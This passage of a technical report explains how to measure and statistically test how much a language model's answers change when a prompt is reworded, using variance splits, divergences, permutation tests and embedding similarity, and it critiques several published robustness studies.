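σ²_question / N + σ²_wording / V + σ²_question×wording / (N × V) + σ²_repeat / (N × V × R)

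Here N is the number of questions, V the number of wordings and R the number of repeats. The third term accounts for wordings that help on some questions and hurt on others. Adding repeats reduces only the last term, and adding questions or wordings reduces it just as well.

Messing tested this on 200 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. Asking each question three times in one wording gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as those from a plan that used the budget for new questions first and then for new wordings. Asking each question once in one wording worked well until the questions ran out, and then the error stopped falling. The plan that went on to add wordings eventually reached half that error.

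A small pilot with a few repeats is therefore a sensible start. *Inv-Entropy* (Song, Ji and colleagues, 2025) also runs every perturbed wording several times, using the repeats to capture sampling randomness and the perturbations to capture the remaining variation.

### Wordings and questions as samples

These five wordings are a sample of the many ways users might ask the question, and the questions in a benchmark are likewise a sample of a larger set. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, connect this to an error that psychologists call the fixed-effect fallacy, in which an experimenter treats a handful of sampled stimuli as the whole population and so attributes their chance peculiarities to the thing under study. An experimenter who takes one answer as representative of a prompt makes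 the same mistake.

Rerunning one wording thousands of times gives a very accurate estimate for that wording, but possibly a poor one for users in general. Messing demonstrated this on 4,676 matches from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. An LLM judge with a single prompt scored the matches, and Messing checked how often the resulting 95% confidence interval contained the average over three judges and five prompts. Coverage was reasonable with 100 matches but fell to 78% with 2,000, because the interval had narrowed around the result for one judge and one prompt.

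The published intervals for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a leaderboard for coding agents, reflect only variation between reruns of the same 89 tasks. These intervals separate four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing allowed for variation across tasks and across harnesses (the software that supplies an agent's instructions and tools), the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

A *mixed-effects model* handles several such sources at once. It describes each score as a sum:

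score = overall average + question effect + wording effect + question-by-wording effect + leftover noise

The question and wording effects are *random*, which means the statistical model represents them as draws from a population and estimates only their variance. Other effects can be *fixed*, which means the statistical model estimates each one separately. Messing treats questions and wordings as random but temperature and language model as fixed, because testers choose those two deliberately.

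A mixed-effects model adds little to the arithmetic above when there is one question with equal numbers of answers per wording. It becomes useful when there are many questions, when some cells have missing answers, or when the tester wants to estimate the effect of a particular change while allowing for other differences. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) uses a mixed-effects model to estimate how formatting choices affect the accuracy of models that answer questions about images. It treats those choices as fixed effects and each combination of model and dataset as a random effect. It estimates that labelling the options with capital instead of lowercase letters raises accuracy by 6 percentage points.

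A statistical model can't make up for a poor sample of wordings. With four or five wordings, the estimated wording variance will be as imprecise as it was in the budget table. The wordings must also all ask for the same thing. Messing's MMLU test originally had a fifth wording that omitted the instruction to answer with a letter, so many responses were cut off before giving an answer. With that wording excluded, the wording terms explained 2.7% of the variance of the average score. Including it and marking the cut-off responses as wrong would have raised that to 70%.

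### What published shares mean

Percentages like these are hard to compare because studies calculate them from different totals. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) applied typos, padding characters, paraphrases and other changes to standard benchmarks. It reports that these perturbations account for up to half of the variance in whether a model answers correctly, and for over half on MMLU, where Messing's figure was 2.7%.

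The two studies used different wordings and models, and they also measured the prompt's share of different quantities. Romanou and colleagues decompose the correctness of single answers, so every question that flips between right and wrong under a perturbation adds to the prompt's share. Messing decomposes the error of an average over 200 questions, where flips in opposite directions largely cancel. Romanou and colleagues' figure is therefore the relevant one for relying on individual answers, and Messing's for comparing average scores.

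Romanou and colleagues also ran each question only once per perturbation. Their full derivation has three terms, for the question, the perturbation and the run, but one run isn't enough to separate the last two, so they describe their prompt share as an upper bound. The bound can be loose. If a tester sampled one answer to each wording in the invented data, the expected variance among the five answers would be 0.166. The tester would attribute all of it to the wording, although the wording contributes only 0.023. Near-deterministic decoding reduces this problem. Romanou and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.5 at temperature 0, for example.

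Haase and colleagues ran each of 10 prompts 100 times on each of 12 models, with every prompt asking for uses of a plastic bottle. They scored the same answers in two ways.

| Source of variance | Originality of ideas | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Repeated sampling | 10.6% | 33.7% |

The rest comes from prompts that suit some models better than others. The prompt has more than three times as much effect as sampling on originality, but sampling has eight times as much effect as the prompt on the number of ideas. Part of this difference may arise because originality is averaged over all the ideas in an answer, about 48, which already smooths out much of the noise. The 36.4% is also a poor guide to the effect of small changes, since five of the ten prompts use a different strategy, such as giving the model a creative persona.

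Cox and colleagues' decomposition shows why the raw share of uncertainty attributed to wording needs its own baseline. They call the variation among answers to the same wording sampling uncertainty and the variation between wordings paraphrase uncertainty, and compute both from embeddings of the answers. For two versions of Llama 2, with six paraphrases and two answers to each, paraphrasing accounted for 52.8% to 54.6% of the total. By their reckoning, a model that ignored phrasing entirely would still score about 50%, because an average of n answers keeps 1/n of the sampling variance.

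With two paraphrases and six answers to each, the shares were 25.5% to 38.0% against a baseline of 16.7%. This apparently clearer effect may be partly an artefact of the formula. Cox and colleagues add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero, so a question on which all twelve answers agree gets a share of exactly one half. If the published figures average the share over questions, these perfectly stable questions raise them. This complicates the finding that the chat version of Llama 2 is more sensitive to phrasing than the base version. Cox and colleagues cite evidence that chat training can collapse a model's output distribution, which would produce more unanimous questions.

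### Greedy decoding as a shortcut

If sampling noise is the problem, one solution is to turn off sampling by running the model at temperature 0, which is known as *greedy decoding*. Flouro and Chadwick (2026), in *Hallucinations Live in Variance*, consider it essential for measuring the effect of paraphrases. They generate k paraphrases of a prompt, decode each one greedily and compute *paraphrase consistency*, the share of answers that match the most common answer:

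PC@k = (number of paraphrases that give the most common answer) / k

If all five wordings had a true compliance rate of 0.9 and the tester sampled one answer to each, all five answers would agree only 59% of the time, so PC@5 would often suggest a sensitivity to wording that doesn't exist. Greedy decoding removes this noise with only one call per wording, and Flouro and Chadwick argue that any remaining disagreement must come from the model itself.

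As with other consistency scores, a higher PC@k can come with worse answers. When Flouro and Chadwick removed about a third of the parameters of Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, its agreement on one question rose from 0.2 to 0.6 because it now named the sun as the largest planet in six of ten answers. This compression raised average agreement from 23.8% to 55.9% in one test. In another, with 50 prompts of each type, it barely changed agreement on arithmetic and reduced it from 44.0% to 23.2% on factual questions. They tested only this model, and they have a patent pending on the compression work.

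The main objection to greedy decoding is that most users receive sampled answers. Suppose that, in the invented data, greedy decoding returned the more common verdict for wordings 1 to 4 and a compliant answer for wording 5, where the sampled answers split evenly. PC@5 would be a perfect 1.0, yet half of the users who asked in that wording would get dangerous advice. Greedy decoding can also exaggerate the effect of a perturbation. If the probability of a "yes" moves from 0.51 to 0.49, the greedy answer may flip, although users would hardly notice a difference. Citing earlier work, Messing adds that in a long chain of reasoning, greedy decoding can lock in early choices that are unrepresentative of the model's usual answers.

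Greedy decoding may not remove the noise. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. On a shared server, the order can depend on which other requests the hardware is processing. If two tokens have almost equal scores, this difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then follows from a different token. Haase and colleagues attribute the variation at temperature 0 to these hardware effects, and note that researchers rarely compare its size with that of prompt effects.

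Variation between repeated runs of the same prompt can be large even at temperature 0. Messing cites a 2025 study by Yuan and colleagues that found standard deviations in accuracy of up to nine percentage points in this setting. That is the maximum, not a typical value, but it is larger than many reported prompt effects. A tester who uses greedy decoding should therefore still send each wording several times. If the repeated answers are identical, one call per wording is enough. If they differ, their disagreement is the noise floor at temperature 0, and the flip rate needs the same correction as before.

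## Comparing two output distributions

A flip rate or a gap in compliance rates summarises one feature of the answers. A *divergence* measures how much two whole output distributions differ, so it can also detect changes among the less common answers. Some divergences require the probability of each answer, while others require only a sample of answers. With a finite sample, almost any divergence will be nonzero even when the wording has no effect, so the tester needs to know how large a value chance alone would produce.

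### Divergences between probabilities

The total variation between wordings 1 and 5 of the invented data is 0.4, as computed earlier from the labels "complies" and "violates". It is also the largest difference between the two distributions in the probability of any set of answers.

The *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence* uses ratios of probabilities instead of differences:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) log( p(y) / q(y) )

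The KL divergence of wording 1 from wording 5 is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or 0.37 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). Swapping the two wordings gives 0.51 nats, so a KL figure is hard to interpret unless the tester states which distribution came first.

KL becomes infinite if an answer has zero probability under q but positive probability under p. If a sixth wording produced 20 compliant answers out of 20, KL(5‖6) would be infinite, even though violations under that wording may just be too rare to appear in 20 answers. A common fix is to add a small constant to every count, but the result depends heavily on the constant: KL(5‖6) is 1.19 nats with 0.5 added to each count and 3.11 nats with 0.01 added.

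The *Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence* avoids the problem by comparing each distribution with their average, m = ½(p + q):

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m)

Here m gives "complies" a probability of 0.7, and JS is 0.10 nats. JS is the same whichever distribution comes first, and it never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69 nats. With base-2 logarithms, the maximum is 1 and JS for the same two wordings is 0.15. Some software returns the square root of JS, which would be 0.32 here if calculated with natural logarithms, so two published JS figures may be on different scales.

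All three measures need a probability for every possible answer. For a multiple-choice question, the tester can read these from the model's token probabilities. Otherwise the tester has to estimate them from counts of sampled answers, and chance differences between the counts inflate the result. For example, two batches of 20 answers to the same wording, with a true compliance rate of 0.9, have an average total variation of 0.07. In free text, almost no answer appears twice, so total variation and JS both reach their maximum and KL is infinite.

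### Distances that need only samples

*Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) works on free text because it asks how similar the answers are, not whether they are identical. The tester chooses a *kernel* k, a similarity function that meets certain mathematical conditions. If Y and Y′ are two independent answers to one wording, and Z and Z′ are two answers to the other, then:

MMD² = E k(Y, Y′) + E k(Z, Z′) − 2 E k(Y, Z)

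If the wording has no effect, answers resemble each other as much across wordings as within them, and MMD² is zero. *Energy distance* has the same structure but uses a distance d in place of a similarity:

energy distance = 2 E d(Y, Z) − E d(Y, Y′) − E d(Z, Z′)

For the invented data, let d be 1 if two answers have different labels and 0 otherwise. As in the noise-floor calculation, the expected disagreement is 0.50 between wordings 1 and 5, 0.18 within wording 1 and 0.50 within wording 5. Energy distance is therefore 2 × 0.50 − 0.18 − 0.50 = 0.32, twice the 0.16 due to the gap in rates in that calculation. MMD² with the matching kernel is also 0.32.

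| Measure | Wordings 1 and 5 (invented data) | What it needs | When it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.4 | A probability for each answer | Reaches its maximum on sampled free text |
| KL(1‖5) | 0.37 nats | A probability for each answer | Infinite if wording 5 never gives an answer that wording 1 allows |
| JS | 0.10 nats | A probability for each answer | Reaches its maximum on sampled free text |
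| MMD² or energy distance | 0.32 | Samples and a similarity or distance | Misses differences that the similarity or distance does not reflect |

The usual estimate of MMD² leaves out comparisons of an answer with itself. This removes the upward bias but can make the estimate slightly negative. For wordings 1 and 2, which have identical counts, the estimate is −0.02.

Researchers have used MMD to check which model a company's interface is running. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) collects completions from the interface and from a trusted copy of the model, then tests whether both sets come from the same distribution. *DiFR* (2025) notes that this approach needs only samples, whereas an alternative test based on token ranks needs the trusted model's internal scores. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) reproduced the MMD test using 25 prompts with 10 completions each and a Hamming kernel, which counts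 the positions at which two texts have the same character.

A Hamming kernel is suitable for detecting a different model, since any change in the text may be evidence of one. It is less suitable for testing robustness, because adding "Please" to the start of "Avoid it unless your doctor has approved it" shifts every later character and makes two answers with the same advice look almost unrelated. MMD values also depend on the kernel, and *Beyond QA Matching* does not compare raw MMD values with its own score because the scales differ.

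### Scoring a fixed answer

A tester who can see token probabilities has another way to handle free text. KL is an average over answers drawn from the first distribution, so for two prompts x and x′ it can be written as:

KL = E over y drawn from p(· | x) of [ log p(y | x) − log p(y | x′) ]

The tester samples answers to the original prompt, has the model compute the probability of each one under both prompts, and averages the differences. This works even if no answer appears twice, but it requires an interface that can compute the probability of text the tester supplies.

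Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, a thesis mainly about attacks, proposes a related metric called R_stab. The model first answers the original prompt with greedy decoding, which gives a fixed reference answer of T tokens. At each position t, the tester gives the model the original prompt and the first t − 1 reference tokens and records the probabilities of every possible next token. The tester repeats this with the perturbed prompt and the same reference tokens. The divergence is the average over positions:

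D(x, x′) = (1/T) Σ JS( p_t(· | x), p_t(· | x′) )

Maloyan uses JS because KL can be infinite, and base-2 logarithms so that the maximum is 1. R_stab then takes the worst perturbation for each prompt:

R_stab = E over x of [ 1 − max over x′ of D(x, x′) ]

A score of 1 means that no allowed perturbation changes the probabilities along the reference answer. A tester can try only some of the allowed perturbations and may miss the worst one, so the measured score can be too high but not too low.

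The fixed reference isolates the effect of the prompt because the output so far is identical under both wordings. If the model wrote freely, it might begin "Avoid" under one wording and "Yes" under the other. By the fifth token, the two next-token distributions would differ largely because the preceding output differed.

However, averaging the divergence along one reference answer also hides what happens after the answers diverge. Suppose that in the invented data the first token settles the advice: "Avoid" leads to a compliant answer and "Yes" to a violation. Wordings 1 and 5 then differ by 0.15 bits at the first position. If the reference is a 40-token answer beginning with "Avoid", and the two prompts give identical probabilities at every later position, the average divergence is 0.15/40, or about 0.004, and the stability score is 0.996. Yet half of the users who ask in wording 5 would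 get dangerous advice. The score is high because the metric leaves out the answers that begin with "Yes" and averages the one difference it measures with 39 zeros.

Using several sampled references would cover more of the possible answers. If the tester replaces JS with KL, sums it over positions, and averages the sums over many references sampled from the original prompt, the result equals the KL divergence between the two complete output distributions. This does not hold for JS. Maloyan also points out that the metric depends on how the tester obtains the reference, and that swapping the original and perturbed prompts changes the divergence. Scores for two models are comparable only if the tester used the same procedure for both.

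An older index scores every wording's answer under every other wording. Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, take N prompts with the same intent, x₁ to x_N, and generate one answer to each, y₁ to y_N. For answer y_j with L_j tokens, they compute how much its log-probability changes when another prompt replaces its own:

ψ = 1/(N(N − 1)) × Σ_i Σ_j (1/L_j) × | log( p(y_j | x_i) / p(y_j | x_j) ) |

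POSIX is the average of ψ over a dataset. A prompt compared with itself contributes zero, whatever answer the model produced. ψ can be above zero even when two prompts produce the same answer. If that answer is ten tokens long and has probability 0.02 under one prompt and 0.01 under the other, ψ is ln(2)/10, or about 0.07. Chatterjee and colleagues intend this to count as sensitivity, because the model's confidence in the answer has changed.

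They tested eight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using 20 variants of each kind per prompt. On the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, changing the template had by far the largest effect. Mistral-7B scored 1.22 for templates, 0.11 for paraphrases and 0.07 for spelling errors. On open-ended requests, its scores were 0.22, 0.24 and 0.18, and paraphrases had the largest effect for every model except the two OLMo models.

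The high template scores may partly reflect the format of the answers. POSIX uses the probability of an exact string, and a template that leads the model to write "(B)" makes "B." less likely even if the model still chooses B. Another drawback is the amount of computation, because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of prompts, and a set of 21 prompts needs 420.

### Distribution-based perturbation analysis

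Many commercial models return only text. Distribution-based perturbation analysis, which Rauba and colleagues built on similarities between answers, works with these models. It has four steps.

1. Sample k answers to the original prompt and k answers to the perturbed one.
2. Convert each answer to an embedding and compute cosine similarities. The set P0 holds the similarities between pairs of original answers, and the set P1 holds the similarities between each original answer and each perturbed answer. With k = 20, P0 has 190 values and P1 has 400.
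3. Compute a discrepancy between P0 and P1. Rauba and colleagues use the JS divergence by default and treat the result as the effect size.
4. Run a *permutation test*. Pool the 2k answers, shuffle them, split them into two new groups of k and recompute the discrepancy. Repeat this B times.

If the wording has no effect, the labels "original" and "perturbed" are arbitrary and the real split should look like a typical shuffled one. The shuffled discrepancies therefore form a *null distribution*, the range of values to expect when there is no effect. The p-value is the chance of a discrepancy at least as large as the observed one when there is no effect:

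p-value = (1 + number of shuffles with a discrepancy at least as large) / (1 + B)

The same logic applies to counts. Wordings 1 and 5 together produced 28 compliant answers out of 40. Of all the ways to divide those 40 answers into two groups of 20, only 1.4% put 18 or more compliant answers in either group, so p = 0.014. This calculation is *Fisher's exact test*, and it requires no random shuffling because the software can count every split.

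The tester must shuffle the answers, not the similarities. With k = 20, each original answer contributes to 19 values in P0 and 20 in P1, so one odd answer affects 39 similarities. Shuffling the similarities would treat them as independent evidence. *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2024), an earlier version of the work, assumed that the similarities were interchangeable. The 2025 version rejects this assumption because the similarities are correlated.

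### The persona study

Rauba and colleagues tried the method on a healthcare question with an added instruction such as "Act as a doctor". They expected four medical roles to leave the answers alone and four other roles to change them. These were the results for GPT-4:

| Role | Effect size (JS) | Significant at the 5% level? |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 0.22 | No |
| Nurse | 0.20 | No |
| Medical practitioner | 0.25 | No |
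| Medical supervisor | 0.22 | No |
| Comedian | 0.32 | Yes |
| Robot from the future | 0.15 | No |
| Reviewer for a machine-learning conference | 0.28 | Yes |
| Child | 0.27 | No |

The test found the score of 0.22 for "doctor" compatible with no effect, although it might look like a moderate shift. Interpreting an effect size therefore requires its null distribution, which also varies between models. For the conference reviewer, GPT-4 and Mistral-7B both scored 0.28, but only GPT-4's result was significant.

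The study gives limited support for the expected pattern. For GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, none of the medical roles had a significant effect, while five of the eight results for the other roles were significant. For the seven smaller models, 7 of 28 results were significant for the medical roles and 6 of 28 for the others. Rauba and colleagues conclude that the smaller models are less robust, but most of the roles that should have changed these models' answers had no significant effect.

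The whole table contains 72 tests, and Rauba and colleagues do not mention correcting for multiple testing. Eighteen are significant at the 5% level, compared with the three or four expected if no role had any effect. A strict correction would require a p-value below 0.0007. At most two results could pass, both for the comedian role, one with GPT-4 and one with Llama-3.1-8B.

### Bins and the missing comparison

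Cosine similarity is a continuous score, so P0 and P1 may have no value in common. JS between the raw sets would then equal its maximum, whatever the prompt. The tester therefore has to bin or smooth the values first, and how they do this affects the result. If all values in P0 lie between 0.91 and 0.94 and all values in P1 lie between 0.86 and 0.89, a single bin from 0.8 to 1.0 gives a JS of zero, while bins of width 0.05 give the maximum of 0.69 nats.

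Rauba and colleagues say they turn each set into an empirical distribution, but they do not specify any bins. Their scores in the persona study run from 0.12 to 0.41, so the software presumably groups or transforms the values. Anyone reproducing the scores would need to look for this step in the released code. The p-value is valid with any bins, provided that the software applies the same rule to every shuffle, but the effect size and the chance of detecting a real shift depend on which bins are used.

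The method's other weakness, which even perfect bins would not fix, is that it never compares perturbed answers with each other. P0 compares original answers with each other, and P1 compares original answers with perturbed ones. To see why this matters in the invented data, let the similarity be 1 if two answers have the same label and 0 otherwise, and treat the compliance rates as exact probabilities.

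| Original → perturbed (invented data) | Agreement in P0 | Agreement in P1 | JS between P0 and P1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording 1 → wording 5 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.06 nats |
| Wording 5 → wording 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

If wording 5 is the original, the method detects no change, although compliance rises from 0.5 to 0.9. It would miss any change from a rate of 0.5, because when the original answers split evenly, an answer to the perturbed prompt agrees with half of them whichever label it has. Embeddings carry more information than two labels, so the method would rarely fail this completely with them, but the result would still depend on which prompt is treated as the original.

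The similarity score captures the shift, because perturbed answers agree with each other 82% of the time, but the method discards those comparisons. MMD and energy distance use all three sets of comparisons and give 0.32 in both directions.

In an appendix, Rauba and colleagues compare several discrepancy measures and describe the conclusions about significance as fairly consistent. But in their figures, all eight roles, including "doctor", have a significant effect with energy distance based on cosine similarity, while only the reviewer and the child do with JS. "Doctor" may therefore have changed GPT-4's answers slightly without the JS-based test detecting it. The choice of encoder can also change which roles are significant.

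### Which null distribution to use

With enough answers, almost any rewording will produce a statistically significant difference. Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025), in *Testing for LLM response differences*, asked LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct whether the statistician "RA Fisher" was great, then asked the same about "R.A. Fisher". With 168,700 answers to each question, the share of "yes" was 0.870 without the dots and 0.948 with them, and the p-value from Fisher's exact test was close to zero. The dots may not explain the whole difference, because the caption to their results words the end of the second question differently.

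Acharyya and colleagues call such a result statistically significant but not operationally significant, because no user would care about the distinction. Their remedy is to replace the single original wording with a set of m wordings that the user considers equivalent. If p̂_j is the observed rate of "yes" for harmless wording j and p̂′ is the rate for the new wording, the test statistic is:

T = min over j of | p̂_j − p̂′ |

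For yes-or-no answers, each of these differences is a total variation distance. The test reports a shift only if T exceeds a threshold, so the new wording must differ from every harmless one by more than that threshold. In the invented data, if wordings 1 to 4 are the harmless set, T for wording 5 is 0.3, its distance from wording 3.

The test's guarantee requires very large samples. The formula for its false-alarm rate includes the term 2m/√r, where m is the number of harmless wordings and r is the number of answers per wording. With four harmless wordings, that term alone stays above 0.05 until r reaches 25,600. The result also depends on which wordings the tester labels harmless. If the tester had included wording 5, a new wording with a compliance rate of 0.5 would pass, because the test would treat an existing failure as normal variation.

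A null based on harmless rewordings is most useful for testing whether one particular factor matters. When Yang and colleagues changed the patient's gender in the medical questions mentioned at the start of this report, DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. It changed 14.1% after a simple paraphrase, and the two rates were statistically indistinguishable. The experiment therefore gave no evidence that changing the gender mattered more than a simple paraphrase, though the 14.9% alone could have been mistaken for gender bias.

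To make the comparison fair, Yang and colleagues had an LLM write paraphrases that changed about the same share of tokens as the edit under study. For each question, they subtracted the JS or KL divergence caused by the paraphrase from the divergence caused by the edit. They used a paired t-test to check whether the average difference was above zero. When they reanalysed an earlier study that had reported sensitivity to patients' gender and to writing style, only 5 of 120 tests were significant. The same approach found clear gender bias in a task of guessing people's occupations from their biographies, so it can detect a real effect.

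Yang and colleagues report that divergences computed for each question detected effects much better than flip rates did, because divergences also capture shifts that leave the preferred answer unchanged.

A test of robustness to paraphrases should take its null distribution from repeated answers to the same wording, as a permutation test does. A paraphrase baseline would subtract the effect the test is meant to measure.

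### Power and multiple tests

The *power* of a test is its chance of detecting a real effect of a given size. With 20 answers per wording, Fisher's exact test gives p < 0.05 about 74% of the time if the true compliance rates are 0.9 and 0.5, but only about 7% of the time if they are 0.9 and 0.8. Raising the power to 80% in the second case would take roughly 200 answers per wording.

Testing several wordings increases the chance of a false alarm. Four independent tests at the 5% level give at least one false alarm 19% of the time when nothing has changed. The *Bonferroni correction*, which Rauba and colleagues recommend as a default, multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. These are the results of comparing wordings 2 to 5 with the original:

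| Comparison (invented data) | Compliant answers | p-value | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording 1 with 2 | 18 and 18 | 1 | 1 |
| Wording 1 with 3 | 18 and 16 | 0.66 | 1 |
| Wording 1 with 4 | 18 and 18 | 1 | 1 |
| Wording 1 with 5 | 18 and 10 | 0.014 | 0.055 |

After the correction, even wording 5 is just short of significance at the 5% level, although its compliant answers fell by nearly half. The correction also reduces power, from 74% to about 50% for detecting a fall from 0.9 to 0.5. A formula in Rauba and colleagues' paper implies that keeping 80% power with four comparisons requires about 42% more answers per wording than with one.

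Some questions can be settled with fewer answers. If the tester only wants to know whether wording matters at all, a single chi-squared test on all five compliance rates gives p ≈ 0.005 and needs no correction, but it doesn't identify which wording is responsible. A tester who suspected from the start that a leading question would cause trouble could also plan to compare only wordings 1 and 5, and the p-value of 0.014 would then need no correction. This is valid only if the tester chose that comparison before seeing the counts.

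The number of shuffles also limits how small a permutation test's p-value can be. With B shuffles, the minimum is 1/(1 + B), so 100 shuffles cannot give a p-value below 0.0099. That is just low enough for five comparisons with a Bonferroni correction. The 72 tests in the persona study would need at least 1,439 shuffles each. Extra shuffles take little compute because they reuse the same answers.

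### A shift not detected and a shift ruled out

A high p-value means that a test failed to find a difference between two distributions, not that they are the same. *LANTERN* (2026) confuses the two when comparing prompts. It obtains a p-value of 0.975 for the word frequencies of benchmark questions before and after perturbation, and concludes that both sets follow the same distribution. Comparing word frequencies can also miss changes in meaning, since changing "now" to "not" would barely affect them.

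A high p-value does not rule out a large difference in compliance. Comparing wordings 1 and 3 gives a p-value of 0.66, but an approximate 95% confidence interval for the change in compliance runs from a fall of 32 percentage points to a rise of 12. Even for wordings 1 and 2, which have identical counts, the interval extends 19 points in each direction.

To show that a rewording is harmless, the tester needs an *equivalence test*. Before looking at the answers, the tester sets a margin, the largest change that would not matter in practice. In the usual procedure, the wordings count as equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin. With a margin of 10 percentage points and two wordings that both truly comply 90% of the time, the tester would need about 155 answers to each for an 80% chance of showing equivalence. The invented data have 20 answers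 per wording, too few to establish equivalence at that margin for any of the four perturbations.

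## Embedding stability: computing it, where it fails and what can replace it

MMD and energy distance work on free text only if the tester supplies a way to score the similarity of two answers, usually the cosine similarity of their embeddings. Many studies skip comparing distributions and report only the average similarity, which is embedding stability. It takes little compute, needs no labels or answer key, and works with any model that returns text. Its main weakness is that two answers with opposite advice about the same drug can have embeddings almost as close as those of two answers that agree.

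### Computing the score

The tester collects n answers to each of K wordings under the same sampling settings, then does the following:

1. Run every answer through the same encoder to get a vector. Encoders have a maximum input length, and software often drops the rest of a long text without warning, so it is worth checking that the longest answers fit.
2. Divide each vector by its length. The results are *unit vectors*, and the cosine similarity of two answers is now just the dot product u · u′.
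3. For each wording, average the similarity over all pairs of its answers. Twenty answers give 190 pairs.
4. For each pair of wordings, average the similarity over all pairs with one answer from each. Two sets of 20 answers give 400 pairs.

Step 3 leaves out the pairing of an answer with itself, which always scores 1. Including it would make a model look more stable than it is, especially with few answers. With two answers per wording, it would halve the apparent spread.

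The within-wording average reflects only sampling noise. The across-wording average reflects both sampling noise and the effect of the wording, so it means little unless the tester also reports the within-wording average.

### Stability without rewording, and rewording without a baseline

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Stability Matters*, use only the within-wording average. For a prompt p with N answers, they define *semantic stability* as:

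S(p) = 1 − 2/(N(N − 1)) × Σ_{i<j} d_ij

Here d_ij is the cosine distance between answers i and j (1 minus their cosine similarity), so S(p) is the average from step 3. Their software writes prompts for a group of LLM agents and computes S(p) from repeated runs. If the score is below a threshold, another agent looks for the unclear part of the prompt and rewrites it.

Across 2,000 prompts, S(p) correlated strongly (0.73) with the prompt's success rate over six runs, but the prompts covered different tasks, and a hard task could easily produce both varied answers and failures. A more direct test ran 50 programming tasks five times each. Replacing S(p) with a divergence between token distributions reduced the share of correct programs from 91% to 83%, the equivalent of four tasks.

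S(p) doesn't measure the effect of prompt perturbations, because the prompt never changes. A prompt could have an S(p) close to 1 and still produce very different answers after a typo.

Li, Kreuzwieser and Peters (2025) do reword the prompts in *When Meaning Stays the Same, but Models Drift*. Their measure, Prompt-Based Semantic Shift (PBSS), is the cosine distance between the answers to two wordings. They used three encoders to convert the answers to vectors. They wrote 750 prompts, covering ten tasks, each with five sets of 15 rewordings, and ran them on nine models at temperatures of 0.2 and 1.3. The average distance ranged from 0.422 for GPT-3.5-Turbo to 0.650 for GPT-Neo-1.3B. All nine models are now old, and some were already old when they were tested.

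It is unclear how much of this distance comes from the change in wording. At a temperature of 1.3, two answers to the same prompt can differ a lot, but Li and colleagues do not report the distance between repeated runs. The diagonal of their distance matrix, where this noise floor would go, contains only zeros. They argue that the drift is not noise because models rank in roughly the same order across encoders and temperatures. But a model whose answers are just more random would also rank consistently badly.

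Some of the statistics also overstate the evidence. For the two largest models, the difference at temperature 0.2 was not significant with any of the three encoders (p = 0.095, 0.24 and 0.11). Combining the encoders gave p = 0.010, but the three sets of scores describe the same answers, so they are not independent evidence.

Some of their rewordings also change the tone and scenario. One prompt asks for a brief explanation of an MRI result for a junior physician, and another asks the model to walk the user through the scan as if the user were a medical trainee. A longer, gentler answer to the second prompt is not obviously a fault. Li and colleagues say that PBSS measures how a model answers rather than what it answers, so it doesn't measure whether the advice changed.

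A workshop paper by Symonov, Palagin and Symonov, in *Geometric and Topological Structure of LLM Responses under Prompt Variations*, supplies the missing baseline. When they repeated the same prompt at a temperature near 0, the average cosine distance was 0.01 to 0.02. Sampling at a higher temperature raised it to between about 0.05 and 0.10 with no change of wording. These were the distances after they changed the prompts:

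| Type of prompt | Paraphrased | Restructured |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Logical | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Instructions to follow | 0.12 | 0.17 |

Paraphrasing factual prompts changed the answers less than resampling did, but restructuring a set of instructions changed them more. Symonov and colleagues do not give the temperature they used for the changed prompts, so some of these distances may also include sampling noise. The two figures for logical prompts have standard deviations of 0.08 and 0.09, which are too large to tell which kind of change has the larger effect.

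### Splitting the dispersion

The variance calculation used earlier for compliance scores also works for embeddings. Let μ be the average of all the unit vectors. The *dispersion* is the average squared distance from μ, and because every vector has length 1, it simplifies to:

E‖u − μ‖² = E‖u‖² − ‖μ‖² = 1 − ‖μ‖²

The expected cosine similarity of two independent answers is μ · μ, or ‖μ‖². Dispersion is therefore 1 minus the expected similarity, so it carries the same information as embedding stability. Symonov and colleagues list average pairwise distance and dispersion as separate characteristics of a set of answers. If the vectors are normalised and the distance is cosine distance, these two measures differ only by a factor of (N − 1)/N.

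The advantage of dispersion is that it splits exactly. If μ_w is the average vector for wording w, and each wording has the same number of answers, then:

1 − ‖μ‖² = average of (1 − ‖μ_w‖²) + average of ‖μ_w − μ‖²

The first term on the right is the within-wording dispersion and the second is the between-wording dispersion. The tester can get the second directly from the averages in steps 3 and 4:

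between-wording dispersion = (K − 1)/K × (average similarity within wordings − average similarity across wordings)

This version needs no further correction for sampling noise because it doesn't pair any answer with itself. The estimate can be slightly negative when the wording has no effect.

### A large change in advice and a small change in the score

Suppose an encoder maps every compliant answer in the invented data ("do not take it") to one vector and every violating answer ("it is fine") to another, and the cosine similarity between the two vectors is 0.9. This value is also invented, but it is plausible because both answers are short pieces of advice about the same drugs.

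Two answers then have a similarity of 1 if they agree and 0.9 if they disagree, so the expected similarity is 1 minus a tenth of the expected disagreement. Within wording 1, the disagreement is 0.18 and the stability is 0.982. The disagreement is 0.50 and the stability is 0.95 both within wording 5 and between wordings 1 and 5.

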